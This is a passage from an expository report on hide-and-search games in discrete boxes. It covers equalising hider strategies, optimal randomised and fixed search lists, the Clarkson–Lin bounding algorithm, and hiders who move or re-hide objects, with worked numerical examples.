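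Clarkson and colleagues proved the same for looks of different lengths. They set aside the lists that hardly ever open some box, which a good searcher would not use, and showed that the expected times for the remaining lists form a set that includes its edge. The hardest part of the proof is handling hiding distributions that make two boxes equally attractive at some point in the search, because a tiny change in such a distribution can swap the order in which the searcher should open them and make her expected times jump.

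### How to recognise a solution

Clarkson and colleagues also proved that a hiding distribution and a mixed search strategy are both optimal if and only if every list in the searcher's mixture is a best response to the hider's distribution and her expected time is the same whichever box he is in. The first condition means she can't lower that time by using another list, and the second means he can't raise it by choosing another box.

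An optimal hider uses every box, which helps explain why every solution meets the conditions. Suppose he never used one box and now moves a tiny probability into it. The searcher's best response is her old list with a few looks in the new box added, the first very late. Those looks delay her if he is in an old box, and if he is in the new one, she takes longer to find him than she used to take on average. He gains either way, so his original distribution was not optimal. For the same reason, adding a box to the game always raises its value, even if the new box is quick and easy to search.

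When the searcher plays optimally against the hider, her expected time equals the value of the game whichever box he is in. If it were longer for some box, he would hide there. It can't be shorter for any box, because he uses every box with some probability and her average, weighted by those probabilities, equals the value. A searcher looking for a randomly placed object has no reason to even out her times. With boxes A and B, her best list took more than twice as long when the object was in B as when it was in A.

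Bram's geometry also explains why she never needs to mix more lists than there are boxes. All the best responses to his distribution take the same average time against it, so their points lie on one line if there are two boxes and on one plane if there are three. Any point on a line segment is a mixture of its two ends, so two lists are enough for two boxes. Any point in a polygon lies in a triangle formed by three of its corners, so three lists are enough for three boxes.

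The hider may have several optimal distributions. In an example from Clarkson and colleagues, a look in the first box takes 1 unit of time and finds a hider there with probability 0.4, while a look in the second takes 0.6 units and finds a hider there with probability 0.64. The hider plays optimally if he chooses the first box with any probability from 8/11 to 40/49. Throughout this range, the searcher's best response is to look in the boxes in the order 1, 2, 1 and repeat, which takes her 3.06 units on average whichever box he is in.

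### Ties

The searcher's best responses to a given distribution are the lists that follow Blackwell's rule, so they can differ only where boxes tie for the highest attractiveness. At a tie she opens each tied box once, in any order, and then the lists agree until the next tie.

When two boxes are equally good to search next, the order doesn't matter if the object was placed at random, but a hider who knows the order can exploit it. With two identical boxes and a detection probability of 0.8, a searcher who breaks ties at random needs 2 looks on average. If the hider learns that she always breaks ties in favour of the left box, he hides in the right one and she needs 2.5 on average, even though each of her looks follows Blackwell's rule.

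The searcher can randomise by drawing a ranking of the boxes before she starts and settling every tie by that ranking. Each ranking produces a list of looks, so with n boxes there are at most n! such lists, and Clarkson and colleagues proved that some mixture of at most n of them is always optimal. She gains nothing by also using lists that settle ties inconsistently. With two boxes, for example, a list that favours the left box at the first tie and the right box at the second gives expected times between those of the two consistent lists, so a mixture of the consistent lists has the same effect. In some games, a single list with varied tie-breaking does as well as the best mixture.

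The hider can use this result to test any distribution he is considering. He works out the searcher's consistent best responses to it, then solves the finite game in which she may use only those responses. If his distribution is optimal in that game, it is also optimal in the full game.

### When equalising at the start is optimal

The equalising strategy is optimal if every box has the same detection probability. One failed look in each box multiplies all the probabilities by the same factor, 1 − q, so Bayes' rule returns them to where they started. The search is then a series of rounds, and within each round the game is the one from the last section in which a look never fails. The searcher draws an order as she would in that game and repeats it until she finds him. If T is the time to open every box once, the value is

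V = T/q − (1/T) × (sum of t_i × t_j over all pairs of boxes).

For boxes that take 1, 2 and 3 minutes, the value was 4.17 minutes with certain detection. With q = 0.5 it is 10.17 minutes, because the searcher completes, on average, one unsuccessful round of 6 minutes.

William Ruckle solved this case in 1991 for looks of equal length, and Bui and colleagues extended the solution to unequal ones. They also found that when the boxes are identical, the searcher needs only two orders, however many boxes there are. She tosses a coin once to decide whether to open the boxes from first to last or from last to first, and uses that order in every round. With ten boxes, the third box comes third in one order and eighth in the other, an average of 5.5, and every other box has the same average.

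Ruckle also solved a game with two boxes, an uncertain box where a look detects the hider with probability q and a sure box where a look never misses. All looks take one unit of time. Against the equalising strategy, the searcher does equally well starting with either box. If she starts with the sure box, a hider in the uncertain box lasts longer. If she starts with the uncertain box and then opens the sure one, a hider in the sure box lasts 2 looks. A hider in the uncertain box lasts 1/q looks on average, plus one more if the first look fails, for an expected total of 1/q + 1 − q. A mixture of the two lists can give equal expected times only if the second list finds him at least as quickly in the uncertain box as in the sure one, so 1/q + 1 − q must be no more than 2. That holds when q is at least 0.618. Below this threshold, a hider in the uncertain box lasts longer whichever list she follows,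 so he should use that box more than the equalising strategy does.

In 1978 Roberts and Gittins studied two boxes with equal look times in which k failed looks in the better box are as informative as k + 1 failed looks in the other, so that (1 − q₁)^k = (1 − q₂)^(k+1). If k = 1, the detection probabilities could be 0.75 and 0.5. They proved that the equalising strategy is optimal for k up to 12. Bui and colleagues quote the theorem as "optimal if and only if" k is at most 12, but the "only if" part is true only in the sense that, for each k from 13 on, the strategy is not optimal for some such pairs. With k = 13 it is still optimal for detection probabilities of about 0.052 and 0.048, but not for 0.248 and 0.232. The limit is surprising because the two boxes become more alike as k grows, and equalising is always optimal when they are identical.

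### A game in which equalising falls short

Lidbetter uses his example of a repeating search to show that equalising can fail. If the hider is in the box being searched, a look finds him with probability 1/2 in box 1 and 15/16 in box 2. Every look takes one unit of time, and each cycle has four looks in box 1 and one in box 2.

The hider's equalising strategy chooses each box with probability proportional to 1/q. These values are 2 for box 1 and 16/15 for box 2, so the hider is in box 1 with probability 15/23, or 0.652. The searcher can begin a best response with either box. She repeats the cycle 1, 2, 1, 1, 1 if she always favours box 1 at a tie, and 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 if she always favours box 2.

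The order of the looks determines her expected time to find him in each box. In the first list, she opens box 2 on the second look. If he is there, she misses him with probability 1/16, and she opens box 2 again five looks later with the same chance of missing him. Her expected time for box 2 is therefore 2 + 5/15 = 7/3. The table gives the times for both lists and for a third, which opens box 1 once and then follows the first list.

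| List | Hider in box 1 | Hider in box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, repeated | 46/15 = 3.067 | 4/3 = 1.333 |
| 1, 2, 1, 1, 1, repeated | 38/15 = 2.533 | 7/3 = 2.333 |
| 1, then 1, 2, 1, 1, 1, repeated | 34/15 = 2.267 | 10/3 = 3.333 |

Against the equalising strategy, each of the first two lists takes 170/69 ≈ 2.464 looks on average. With either list, the searcher takes longer if the hider is in box 1, so no mixture of the two can make her times equal across the boxes. The equalising strategy is therefore not optimal, and the hider gains by using box 1 more often.

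As he shifts probability towards box 1, she begins with that box and has no choice to make until the shift is large enough to create a new tie. That happens when the boxes are equally attractive after one failed look in box 1. The condition is p₁ × 1/2 × 1/2 = p₂ × 15/16, which gives p₁ = 15/19, or 0.789. Her best responses are now the second and third lists in the table. She takes longer to find him in box 1 with the second list and longer to find him in box 2 with the third, so some mixture makes the times equal. If she follows the second list with probability w, she needs

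(38/15)w + (34/15)(1 − w) = (7/3)w + (10/3)(1 − w),

which gives w = 16/19. She follows the second list 16 times in 19 and the third list 3 times in 19. Her expected time is then 142/57 looks, or 2.491, in either box, and since both lists are best responses to his distribution, this is the value of the game.

In the second list she opens box 2 on looks 2, 7, 12 and so on, and in the third on looks 3, 8, 13 and so on, so she randomises only whether to open it one look later. If she always followed the second list, he would hide in box 1 and she would need 2.533 looks on average, less than 2% above the value. If she always followed the third, he would hide in box 2 and she would need 3.333, about a third above the value.

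### What a failed look teaches the searcher

How much the searcher learns from a failed look depends on the box. In Lidbetter's game, the equalising hider is in box 1 with probability 0.652. A failed look in box 1 lowers this to 0.484, which leaves the searcher about as uncertain as she could be, while a failed look in box 2 raises it to 0.968, so she is almost certain he is in box 1.

Clarkson and Lin (2023), in *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations*, use two measures of a look's usefulness. If a look takes time t and finds a hider who is in the box with probability q, its immediate benefit is q/t, the chance of finding that hider per unit of time. Each failed look multiplies the odds that the hider is in the box by 1 − q, which lowers the logarithm of the odds by −log(1 − q). The future benefit is this reduction per unit of time, −log(1 − q)/t. In Lidbetter's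 game, box 2 has 1.9 times the immediate benefit of box 1 but 4 times the future benefit.

The equalising strategy depends only on the immediate benefits of each look. A hider who could change boxes after every look without penalty would lose nothing by using it, because the searcher's information would immediately be out of date. A hider who has to stay put should avoid boxes where the searcher learns a lot from an unsuccessful look, because she uses that knowledge to choose her later looks.

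Clarkson and Lin tested this explanation on 5,000 random games with two boxes. The equalising strategy was not optimal in 3,049 of them. In 3,001 of those, the optimal hider used the box with the smaller future benefit more often than the equalising strategy does, and in the other 48 he used it less often. Ruckle's game shows the same pattern. The sure box has an infinite future benefit, since one failed look there rules it out. As the detection probability q of the uncertain box falls, so does its future benefit, and the hider moves further from the equalising strategy. When q is between 0.382 and 0.618, he makes the two boxes equally good to search only after one failed look in the uncertain box. When q is between 0.276 and 0.382, he does so only after two. With q = 0.5, he hides in the uncertain box with probability 4/5 instead of 2/3, which raises the searcher's expected time from 2.33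 looks to 2.4.

Future benefit is a good guide to the direction of the shift, but not to whether one is needed. Two boxes with the same q and different look times have different future benefits, yet the equalising strategy is optimal for them. Future benefit can also give the wrong direction. In the pair with detection probabilities of 0.248 and 0.232, the hider does best by using the better box slightly more than the equalising strategy does.

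### Closing in on the value

Few games have solutions as simple as Lidbetter's, because in most the searcher's list never settles into a cycle. Bram suggested approximating the answer by improving the hiding distribution step by step, then solving a small game made up of the searcher's best responses to distributions near the best one found. His procedure did not guarantee accuracy. In 2015 Lin and Singham proposed narrowing the gap between an upper and a lower bound on the value but did not prove that the bounds would meet, and Clarkson and Lin found a version that always works.

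Their algorithm starts with n lists for the searcher, all of them best responses to the equalising strategy, and repeats three steps.

1. Solve the finite game in which the searcher may use only the lists collected so far. Having fewer lists can only hurt her, so the value of this game is an upper bound on the true value.
2. Take the hider's best distribution in that game and work out the searcher's best response to it among all lists. Since the hider can guarantee himself that time by using the distribution, it is a lower bound.
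3. Add the new list to the collection and start again, unless the bounds are close enough.

The algorithm also needs a minimum probability for each box. Without it, the hider may put all his probability in one box in the first round. The searcher's best response would then never open the others, so adding it to the collection would not help her, and the calculation would stall. Clarkson and Lin derived the minimum from an upper limit on the value, the sum of t/q over all boxes, which is what a hider who could move freely would achieve. A distribution can't be optimal if it makes a box so unlikely that the searcher would not open it before that much time had passed. In the house, the limit is 2.5 + 10 = 12.5 minutes, so an optimal thief hides in the hall with probability of at least 0.058.

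Applied to the house, the algorithm settles the value to two decimal places in four rounds.

| Round | Probability of the study | Lower bound (minutes) | Upper bound (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.942 | 10.90 | 11.25 |
| 2 | 0.909 | 11.06 | 11.21 |
| 3 | 0.883 | 11.15 | 11.18 |
| 4 | 0.889 | 11.15 | 11.15 |

Both starting lists take longer when the keys are in the study, so in the first round the thief hides them in the hall with only the minimum allowed probability. The searcher responds by opening the study three times before she tries the hall. Once she adds that list to her collection, he can no longer rely on the study so heavily, and the probabilities settle at 8/9 for the study and 1/9 for the hall.

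The searcher then always opens the study first, whereas she would search the hall twice first if she had mislaid the keys herself. After that, the rooms are equally good to search next. She goes to the hall about 96.5% of the time and otherwise searches the study again. Her search takes 11.15 minutes on average, whichever room the keys are in.

The number of rounds grows with the number of boxes. In Clarkson and Lin's random games, bringing the bounds within one part in a million of each other took an average of 6.6 rounds with two boxes and 113 with eight.

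### How much equalising loses

A hider can work out t/q for each box by hand, but finding the optimal distribution usually takes a computer. Clarkson and Lin measured how much he loses by relying on t/q instead. They drew look times at random between 1 and 5 and detection probabilities from four ranges. For each range, they generated 1,000 games per box, so 2,000 games with two boxes and 8,000 with eight. The loss in the table is how far the searcher's expected time falls below the value of the game.

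| Range of detection probabilities | Equalising optimal, 2 boxes | 3 boxes | 5 boxes | Average loss, 2 boxes | 5 boxes | 8 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 43% | 21% | 7% | 0.32% | 0.74% | 0.88% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 30% | 13% | 4% | 0.07% | 0.13% | 0.15% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 64% | 56% | 44% | 0.06% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 87% | 92% | 98% | 0.04% | 0.001% | 0.00003% |

They did not check how often equalising is exactly optimal with eight boxes, because the test could require 40,320 lists for a single game.

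Equalising is rarely optimal in the first two ranges, yet it loses less than 1% on average in all four. It balances the boxes only at the start, so its loss depends on the size of the detection probabilities. If they are high, the searcher is likely to find the hider while the boxes are still nearly balanced, but if they are low, the search continues long after that. The spread of the probabilities matters too, because a wide range produces boxes with very different future benefits. This explains why the loss is largest in the first range.

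Adding boxes makes the search longer, which gives the searcher more time to use what she learns. In the first two ranges, equalising performs worse as a result. In the other two it improves, and Clarkson and Lin's explanation is that future benefits vary less as boxes are added and that an extra box prolongs the search less when detection probabilities are high.

The loss in some random games is larger than the average, but rarely much larger. In the first range, the loss was below 1.8% in 95% of games for every number of boxes tested. It is 1.1% in Lidbetter's game and 0.7% in the house, where the thief loses about five seconds. The loss is larger in Ruckle's game, where a look in one of the boxes always finds a hider who is there, so that box falls outside the ranges in the table. If the other box has a detection probability of 0.3, the search lasts 3.56 looks on average when the hider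 equalises and 3.72 under the optimal distribution, so the hider loses about 4% by equalising.

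## When the searcher need not randomise

Almost every searcher facing a hider in this report so far has tossed a coin or chosen her sequence of looks at random. She randomises to make her expected result the same whichever box the hider chooses, but a fixed sequence can sometimes achieve this too.

### Effort that divides freely

In Koopman's problem with the exponential detection function, the searcher spends z_i of her total effort Z in place i, where the detection rate is a_i. Suppose an opponent, instead of nature, now chooses the place.

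Nakai proved that the hider should pick place i with probability p_i = (1/a_i)/S, where S is the sum of 1/a_i over all the places, and that the searcher should spend the same share of Z there. Then a_i z_i equals Z/S in every place, so she finds him with probability 1 − exp(−Z/S) wherever he is. She can't do better against his probabilities, because p_i a_i is the same everywhere and equal marginal returns therefore require equal a_i z_i.

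With two places, detection rates of 1 and a budget of 1, she has these options.

| How she spends one unit of effort | Chance if he is in the first place | Chance if he is in the second place |
|---|---|---|
| 0.924 and 0.076, the best plan if nature chose the first place with probability 0.7 | 0.603 | 0.074 |
| An even split | 0.393 | 0.393 |
| All in one place, chosen by a coin toss | 0.316 | 0.316 |

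If the searcher uses the plan meant for a randomly placed object, a hider who knows this goes to the place she neglects. Splitting her effort evenly and tossing a coin both prevent that, but the coin toss is worse because it puts all her effort into one place, where returns diminish. Iida, Hohzaki and Sato (1994), in *Hide-and-Search Game with the Risk Criterion*, point out that the searcher's only optimal strategy in a game of this form is a fixed one, so she does worse by randomising.

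The same division of effort is optimal for every budget, because any amount of unsuccessful effort in these proportions leaves the probabilities of the hider's locations unchanged. In the game with whole looks, the hider had to weigh a look's chance of success against what the searcher would learn if it failed. With divisible effort, the rate a_i measures both, so equalising is exactly optimal for him.

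If the woman in the house could divide her time this finely, and part of a look gave a proportional part of its benefit, she would spend 15% of her time in the hall and 85% in the study. The thief would hide the keys in the hall with probability 0.15, and she would find them in 8.5 minutes on average, compared with 11.15 minutes when she can only take whole looks.

An intelligent hider can still make a search not worth starting. Iida and colleagues give the searcher a reward R for finding the hider and subtract the cost of her effort. Suppose each unit of effort costs 1 and there are again two places with detection rates of 1. If the hider is placed at random, with probability 0.7 of being in the first place, the first bit of effort there has an expected return of 0.7R per unit, so the searcher should start if R is above 1.43. An intelligent hider chooses each place with probability 0.5,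 so the searcher should start only if R is above 2.

### When splitting fails

If returns to search effort rise at first, the coin toss beats the even split. With the detection function z²/(1 + z²), tossing a coin to choose which place gets the whole unit of effort finds the hider with probability 0.25, wherever he is, while the even split finds him with probability 0.2. Under exhaustive search, where each place takes one unit to cover and returns are constant, both methods give 0.5.

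A whole look is an extreme case of rising returns because an unfinished look achieves nothing. The searcher therefore has to randomise in the one-look game. But if she has many looks, she can spread them over the boxes in a fixed order, much as she would spread divisible effort.

### A list that repays the first box's head start

When two identical boxes each have a look time of 1 and a detection probability of one half, the value of the game is 3.5 looks. The searcher can achieve this by tossing a coin once to decide which box comes first in every round. William Ruckle found that the searcher can also achieve it without randomising, by opening the boxes in the order 1, 2 in the first round and 2, 1 in every round after that.

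To check this, split the search into rounds of two looks. Whichever box the hider is in, each round finds him with probability one half, so on average the searcher completes one unsuccessful round, which takes 2 looks. If he is in box 1, the final round takes 1 look if it is the first round and 2 if it is a later one. These cases are equally likely, so the average is 1.5. If he is in box 2, the final round takes 2 looks if it is the first and 1 if it is later, which also averages 1.5. The expected total is therefore 3.5 looks for either box.

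The hider gains nothing by reading this list in advance. He knows which box comes first in each round, but not in which round the searcher will find him, because that depends on whether her looks fail. This uncertainty means she doesn't need to toss a coin.

For other detection probabilities, each round has a weight equal to the chance that the search ends in it. The first round has weight q, the second has weight q(1 − q), and so on, and the weights add up to 1. For the two boxes to have equal expected times, each must come first in rounds whose weights add up to one half.

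If q is above one half, the searcher has to randomise, because the first round has more than half the total weight and the later rounds together weigh only 1 − q, too little to make up for one box coming second in the first. If q is one half or less, she can always balance the shares by starting each round with the box that has more of its share left to fill. With q = 0.4, the weights are 0.4, 0.24, 0.144, 0.086 and so on, so box 1 comes first in round 1, box 2 in rounds 2, 3 and 4, and box 1 in rounds 5 and 6. The next round always fits, because the box with more left to fill needs at least half of the remaining weight, and the next round takes only a fraction q of it, which is at most half.

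For any number of identical boxes, two search orders are enough, and Bui and colleagues proved that a fixed list can combine them if and only if q is at most one half.

When q is small, the searcher has many such lists. With two boxes and q = 0.1, the first six rounds have a total weight of less than one half. She can therefore search the boxes in either order in each of these rounds and correct any imbalance later, so there are at least 64 optimal lists.

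### Boxes that differ

Bui and colleagues extended the argument to boxes with different look times. If every box has the same detection probability q, going round the circle from a random starting box mixes n lists. The next round takes a fraction q of the remaining weight, and the list with the most left to fill needs at least 1/n of that weight, so the round always fits if q is at most 1/n.

One of their examples has three boxes with q = 0.2 and look times of 2, 2.88 and 5.12. If the searcher randomised, she would choose box 1, 2 or 3 with probability 0.2, 0.288 or 0.512 and start every round from that box, going round the circle. Instead, she can start from box 1 in the first round, from box 2 in the next two rounds and from box 3 in all the others. The chances that the search ends in these three sets of rounds are 0.2, 0.16 + 0.128 = 0.288 and 0.512, the same as the probabilities for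 the random choice. Either way, the search takes 46.9 units of time on average, whichever box the hider is in.

Above that limit, whether a fixed list works can depend on the exact value of q. If a fast box takes 1 minute to search and a slow one takes 4, the slow box must come first in rounds whose weights sum to 0.8, and the fast box in rounds whose weights sum to 0.2.

| Detection probability in both boxes | Which box comes first in an optimal fixed list |
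|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | The one with more of its share left to fill |
| 0.6 | No optimal fixed list exists |
| 0.75 | Slow and fast in turn, starting with slow |
| 0.8 | Slow in the first round, fast in all the others |
| Above 0.8 | No optimal fixed list exists |

At 0.6, the slow box must come first in round 1 because the round's weight is too much for the fast box. Each box then has 0.2 left to fill, but round 2 weighs 0.24, so it fits in neither.

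Boxes with different detection probabilities need a further condition. The searcher can offset a head start only if the boxes tie again later, and they keep tying only if the best order of looks repeats in a cycle. For two boxes with such a cycle, Bui and colleagues proved that a fixed list is optimal if a hider survives one full cycle with probability at least one half. Detection probabilities of 0.5 and 0.293 just meet this condition, because a cycle has one look in the first box and two in the second. The theorem holds even when the equalising strategy is not the hider's best.

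They argue that assuming a cycle is hardly a restriction, because cycles can match any set of detection probabilities as closely as one likes. A close match may need a very long cycle, though, and the hider will probably be found before it ends. In the house with the hall and the study, the match is never exact. Against the optimal thief the two rooms tie only once, so the searcher has only two best lists to choose from and no later tie at which to balance them. She therefore has to randomise, and her search then takes 11.15 minutes. If she always used the list she chooses more often, the thief would always hide in the study, and she would need only about one second longer.

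In Lidbetter's game, where the detection probabilities are 1/2 and 15/16, ties recur, but the first cycle after a tie finds the hider with probability 15/16. The searcher should use her two lists with probabilities 16/19 and 3/19. No fixed list can reproduce these probabilities, because 15/16 is larger than either of them.

Reliable looks don't always force the searcher to randomise. Clarkson and colleagues found games in which repeating the boxes in the order 1, 2, 1 is optimal, including the one in which the hider has a whole range of optimal distributions. Two failed looks in box 1 must be as informative as one in box 2, and q₁ must equal 1 − t₂/t₁. For example, a look in box 1 could take 1 minute and succeed with probability 0.5, while a look in box 2 takes half a minute and succeeds with probability 0.75. A hider in either box then survives a full cycle only one time in four, and the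 search takes 2.33 minutes on average. The look time in box 1 happens to balance the two boxes without a tie over which to search next. A small change in any of the four numbers breaks this balance, and Clarkson and colleagues call such cases rare.

### The price of a fixed list

When no fixed list is optimal, the searcher may still want the best one she can find. Its expected search time must be the same whichever box the hider is in, because otherwise she could shift some looks towards the slower box and improve her worst case. Equal times are not sufficient, however. For two identical boxes with q = 0.5, Bui and colleagues give a list that takes 3.61 looks on average for either box, though the value is 3.5. The list wastes time by searching one box repeatedly while the other is more likely to hold the hider.

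When q is above one half, always looking in the likelier box conflicts with evening out the average search times for the two boxes. With q = 2/3, a searcher who always follows Blackwell's rule against an even hiding distribution must open each box once per round. Her best order of that kind is 1, 2 and then 2, 1 for ever, which takes 2.67 looks on average if the hider is in box 2. She can lower this to 2.58 by opening 1, 2 and then repeating 2, 2, 1, 1. Some of those looks go to the less likely box, but they make her average times for the two boxes more nearly equal.

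Bui and colleagues conjecture that this is the best fixed list for q = 2/3, and that a similar pattern is best for q = 3/4, 4/5 and so on. The table compares these lists with the value of the game. In the last row, where a look in the right box never fails, any fixed order takes 2 looks if the hider chooses the box the searcher opens last.

| Detection probability in both boxes | Best known fixed list, in looks | Value with randomising, in looks | Extra time |
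|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 0% |
| 0.67 | 2.58 | 2.50 | 3% |
| 0.75 | 2.35 | 2.17 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 2.11 | 1.72 | 23% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 33% |

Randomising is worth most when the first look or two will probably settle the search.

### The case against dice

Bui and colleagues prefer fixed plans because a commander may struggle to defend a decision made by rolling a die, especially when lives are at stake. Even a correct draw can look like a mistake afterwards. In Lidbetter's game, the searcher uses the rarer of her two lists 3 times in 19. If she draws that list and the hider is in box 2, she needs one more look on average than she would have with the other list, and critics will ask why she didn't use the other one. She may start to doubt the draw herself.

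A searcher who follows a fixed list can still be criticised for its order. If her list is 1, 2, 2, 1 and the hider is in box 2, someone can ask why she began with box 1. She can answer that her expected time was the same for both boxes and that no other plan guarantees a shorter one. Randomising is also easier than it sounds, since she needs only one draw, before the search starts.

Tossing a coin has an advantage over following a fixed list when the searcher is unsure of the detection probability, q. For two identical boxes, tossing it once to decide which box comes first in every round is optimal for any q. The list that starts 1, 2 and then repeats 2, 1 forever is optimal only if q is 0.5. If q is 0.8, a hider who knows the list chooses box 2 and is found after 2.3 looks on average, compared with 2 if the searcher tosses the coin.

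### If the hider learns the plan

An optimal fixed list, unlike the result of a random draw, does not need to be kept secret, because a hider who sees it before choosing his box is no better off. Whether this holds depends on the hider's goal and on whether he must stay in the box he chose.

The list makes the average times equal, but not the chances of detection by a given moment. Suppose q is one half and the hider knows that the searcher must stop after one look. If she follows 1, 2, 2, 1, he hides in box 2 and she has no chance of finding him, while a coin toss would give her a chance of 0.25. If he knows she must stop after three looks, he hides in box 1 and she finds him with probability 0.5, against 0.625 if she tosses a coin for the first look of each round. Lin and Singham (2016) showed in *Finding a hider by an unknown deadline* that one randomised strategy gives the searcher the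 best guaranteed chance for every deadline at once, even against a hider who knows the deadline when she doesn't. When effort is divisible, splitting it evenly also gives the best guaranteed chance for every deadline, without randomising.

A hider who can change boxes between looks can always evade a searcher whose fixed list he has read, because he can be in a box she isn't about to open. The moonshiner Norris describes has a weaker advantage, since his spies tell him only where the searcher has already looked.

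A fixed division of effort is harder to exploit. If the searcher works in all the places at once, in proportion to 1/a, her chance of finding the hider in the next moment is the same in every place, so he gains nothing by moving. She can safely publish the hours she will spend in each area, but not the track she will follow there, because a hider who has seen the track can sit in one of its gaps. A single aircraft that alternates between two areas isn't searching both at once, so a hider who can see it coming and move quickly enough can stay in the area it has just left.

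## Hiders who move, and searches with a deadline

A searcher who has just looked in one of two drawers without finding the keys knows they are more likely to be in the other. If the thief can move them between looks, he can put them in the drawer she has just searched, making what she learned useless. In the version of Norris's game where moving is free, the hider sees where she looks and can change boxes after every look.

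### Moving at no cost

In Lidbetter's game, a look in the hider's box finds him with probability 1/2 if it is box 1 and 15/16 if it is box 2. The equalising hider is in box 1 with probability 0.652, and a failed look there lowers this to 0.484. After a failed look in either box, a hider who can move restores the probability to 0.652 by moving to the searched box with probability 0.326 if he is in the other one.

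That 0.326 is also the chance that the look would find him. The rule works for any number of boxes. After a failed look, a hider in another box moves into the box she has just searched with probability equal to the chance that the look would find him. He could also draw a new box from the equalising probabilities after every look. He would then move more often but would not need to watch her.

Every look now starts from the same probabilities, so equalising is exactly optimal for him, whatever the detection probabilities q and look times t. If M is the sum of t/q over all the boxes, a look that takes time t finds him with probability t/M, whichever box she opens. Her expected search time is therefore M, whatever order she searches in.

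She can hold him to M by opening each box with probability proportional to 1/q, regardless of her earlier looks. Each look then has the same chance of finding him wherever he is, so he gains nothing by moving. Her probabilities do not depend on how long each look takes, because a long look delays detection equally for a hider in any box, but his do, because she prefers short looks and he has to make her indifferent between the boxes. In the house with the hall and the study, she opens the hall with probability 5/13, and the thief hides there with probability 1/5.

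In Lidbetter's game, M is 2 + 16/15 = 46/15, or 3.07 looks, compared with 2.49 for a hider who stays put. The searcher saves 0.58 looks against the stationary hider by learning from her failures.

| Game | Hider stays put | Hider moves freely |
|---|---|---|
| Two drawers, looks never miss | 1.5 looks | 2 looks |
| Lidbetter's game | 2.49 looks | 3.07 looks |
| The hall and the study | 11.15 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
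| Ten identical boxes, looks never miss | 5.5 looks | 10 looks |
| Ten identical boxes, q = 0.1 | 95.5 looks | 100 looks |

With n identical boxes, learning from failed looks saves the searcher (n − 1)/2 looks on average, whatever the detection probability. This is nearly half the search when looks are reliable, but only a small fraction when they often miss and the search is long.

Norris recommended the searcher's random strategy for practical situations where the rules of his game don't hold. A hider might wait until the search has begun before he sets up, or suspend his operation for a while at a safe moment. Neither helps him against a searcher whose next look never depends on her last. In the house, this strategy adds 1.35 minutes to her average search time if the thief turns out to be unable to move.

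### Moving at a price

Suppose the moonshiner in Norris's example, who earns one unit a day and pays a fixed sum for each move, has three identical areas to choose from. Each day the agent searches one area, and if the still is there, she finds it with probability q. Before he is caught, the moonshiner earns 3/q units on average if moving is free and 3/q − 1 if he can't move at all. Being able to move freely is therefore worth one day's profit to him in total.

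Norris showed that the hider should never move if moving costs more than 2 units. The agent can then search the areas in a random order and repeat that order, as she would against a hider who can't move. Once he has seen the order, his best move is out of the area she is about to search and into the one she has just searched. This delays her next search of his area by two days, which is worth at most 2 units to him.

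If the cost of moving, m, is at most 1, the moonshiner restores equal probabilities after every failed look and earns 3/q − 2m/3. He moves two-thirds of a time on average, however long he survives. The agent searches the same area twice in a row with probability (1 − m)/(3 − m). This probability falls from one-third when m = 0 to zero when m = 1, because she has less need to guard against his return to an area she has just searched.

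When moving costs between 1 and 2 units, the agent's probabilities depend on how many looks she has made, and Norris found only a partial solution even for these identical areas. With two boxes, he could solve the game for any cost. A cost high enough to stop all movement usually exists there too, but not if looks never miss in one box and sometimes miss in the other. A searcher who assumed the hider couldn't move would open the box where looks never miss once and never return to it, so the hider would then move into it whatever the cost.

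### Re-hiding several objects

Moving can also help a hider with several objects. If looks never miss, this hider chooses each set of boxes with probability proportional to the product of the times it takes to look in them. Weber compared what happens when each side can or can't change its plans during the search. The hider may re-hide the remaining objects only in boxes that the searcher hasn't opened.

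| | Hider leaves the objects in place | Hider can re-hide them |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher keeps to a fixed order | V | More than V |
| Searcher can revise her order | V | V |

The entry above V was only a conjecture in Weber's talk, but Lidbetter's review confirms that the search then generally takes longer.

The other three entries are equal because of the hiding distribution. With two objects in boxes that take 1, 2 and 3 minutes to search, the products for the three pairs are 2, 3 and 6. If the searcher finds an object in the 3-minute box, only the pairs with products 3 and 6 are still possible. Both products share the factor 3, so the other object is in the 1-minute box with probability 1/3 and in the 2-minute box with probability 2/3. These are the best probabilities for hiding one object in those two boxes.

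The same happens with any number of boxes. Finding an object leaves only the sets that include the opened box, and that box's look time cancels out. Finding a box empty rules out the sets that include it and leaves the proportions of the others unchanged. The remaining objects are therefore always optimally hidden, and a hider who re-hid them optimally would use the current probabilities.

The searcher's best plan doesn't have this property. Suppose she has opened one of four boxes, and the remaining three take 1, 2 and 3 minutes. Against a hider who can re-hide, Weber's formula gives these probabilities for her next look.

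| Objects still hidden | 1-minute box | 2-minute box | 3-minute box |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Two | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.41 |

A searcher with a fixed order must use the same probabilities whether or not her first look found something. Those probabilities are wrong in at least one of the two cases, and a hider who can re-hide exploits the error. But if all the boxes take the same time to search, every probability is one-third in both cases, so a fixed order does not put her at a disadvantage.

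When the hiding places aren't separate boxes, being able to revise her plan can help the searcher even if the objects stay in place. In another of Weber's examples, two objects lie on a circular path of length 1, and the searcher digs outwards from a starting point, extending either end of her tunnel. If she must fix her plan in advance, the hider puts the objects exactly opposite each other, and she digs 3/4 of the circle on average. If she could revise, she would use the position of the first object to go straight to the second, and would never dig more than half the circle. The hider's best strategy is then to place the two objects independently at random, which makes her dig 2/3 of the circle on average.

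Csóka and Lidbetter (2015), in *The solution to an open problem for a caching game*, consider a hider who buries his objects. He can dig 1 metre in total, and the searcher can dig less than 1.5. With two objects and two places, he picks one of three plans with equal probability: bury one object half a metre down in each place, bury both in the first place at half a metre and 1 metre, or bury both in the second place at those depths. When the searcher finds an object half a metre down, the other is equally likely to be below it or in the other place, and she can't dig far enough to check both. She finds both objects one time in three.

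After the first find, the second object is again as well hidden as possible. Researchers had conjectured that this is true in all games of this kind, but Csóka and Lidbetter report that Csóka found it is not always true.

### Surviving until a deadline

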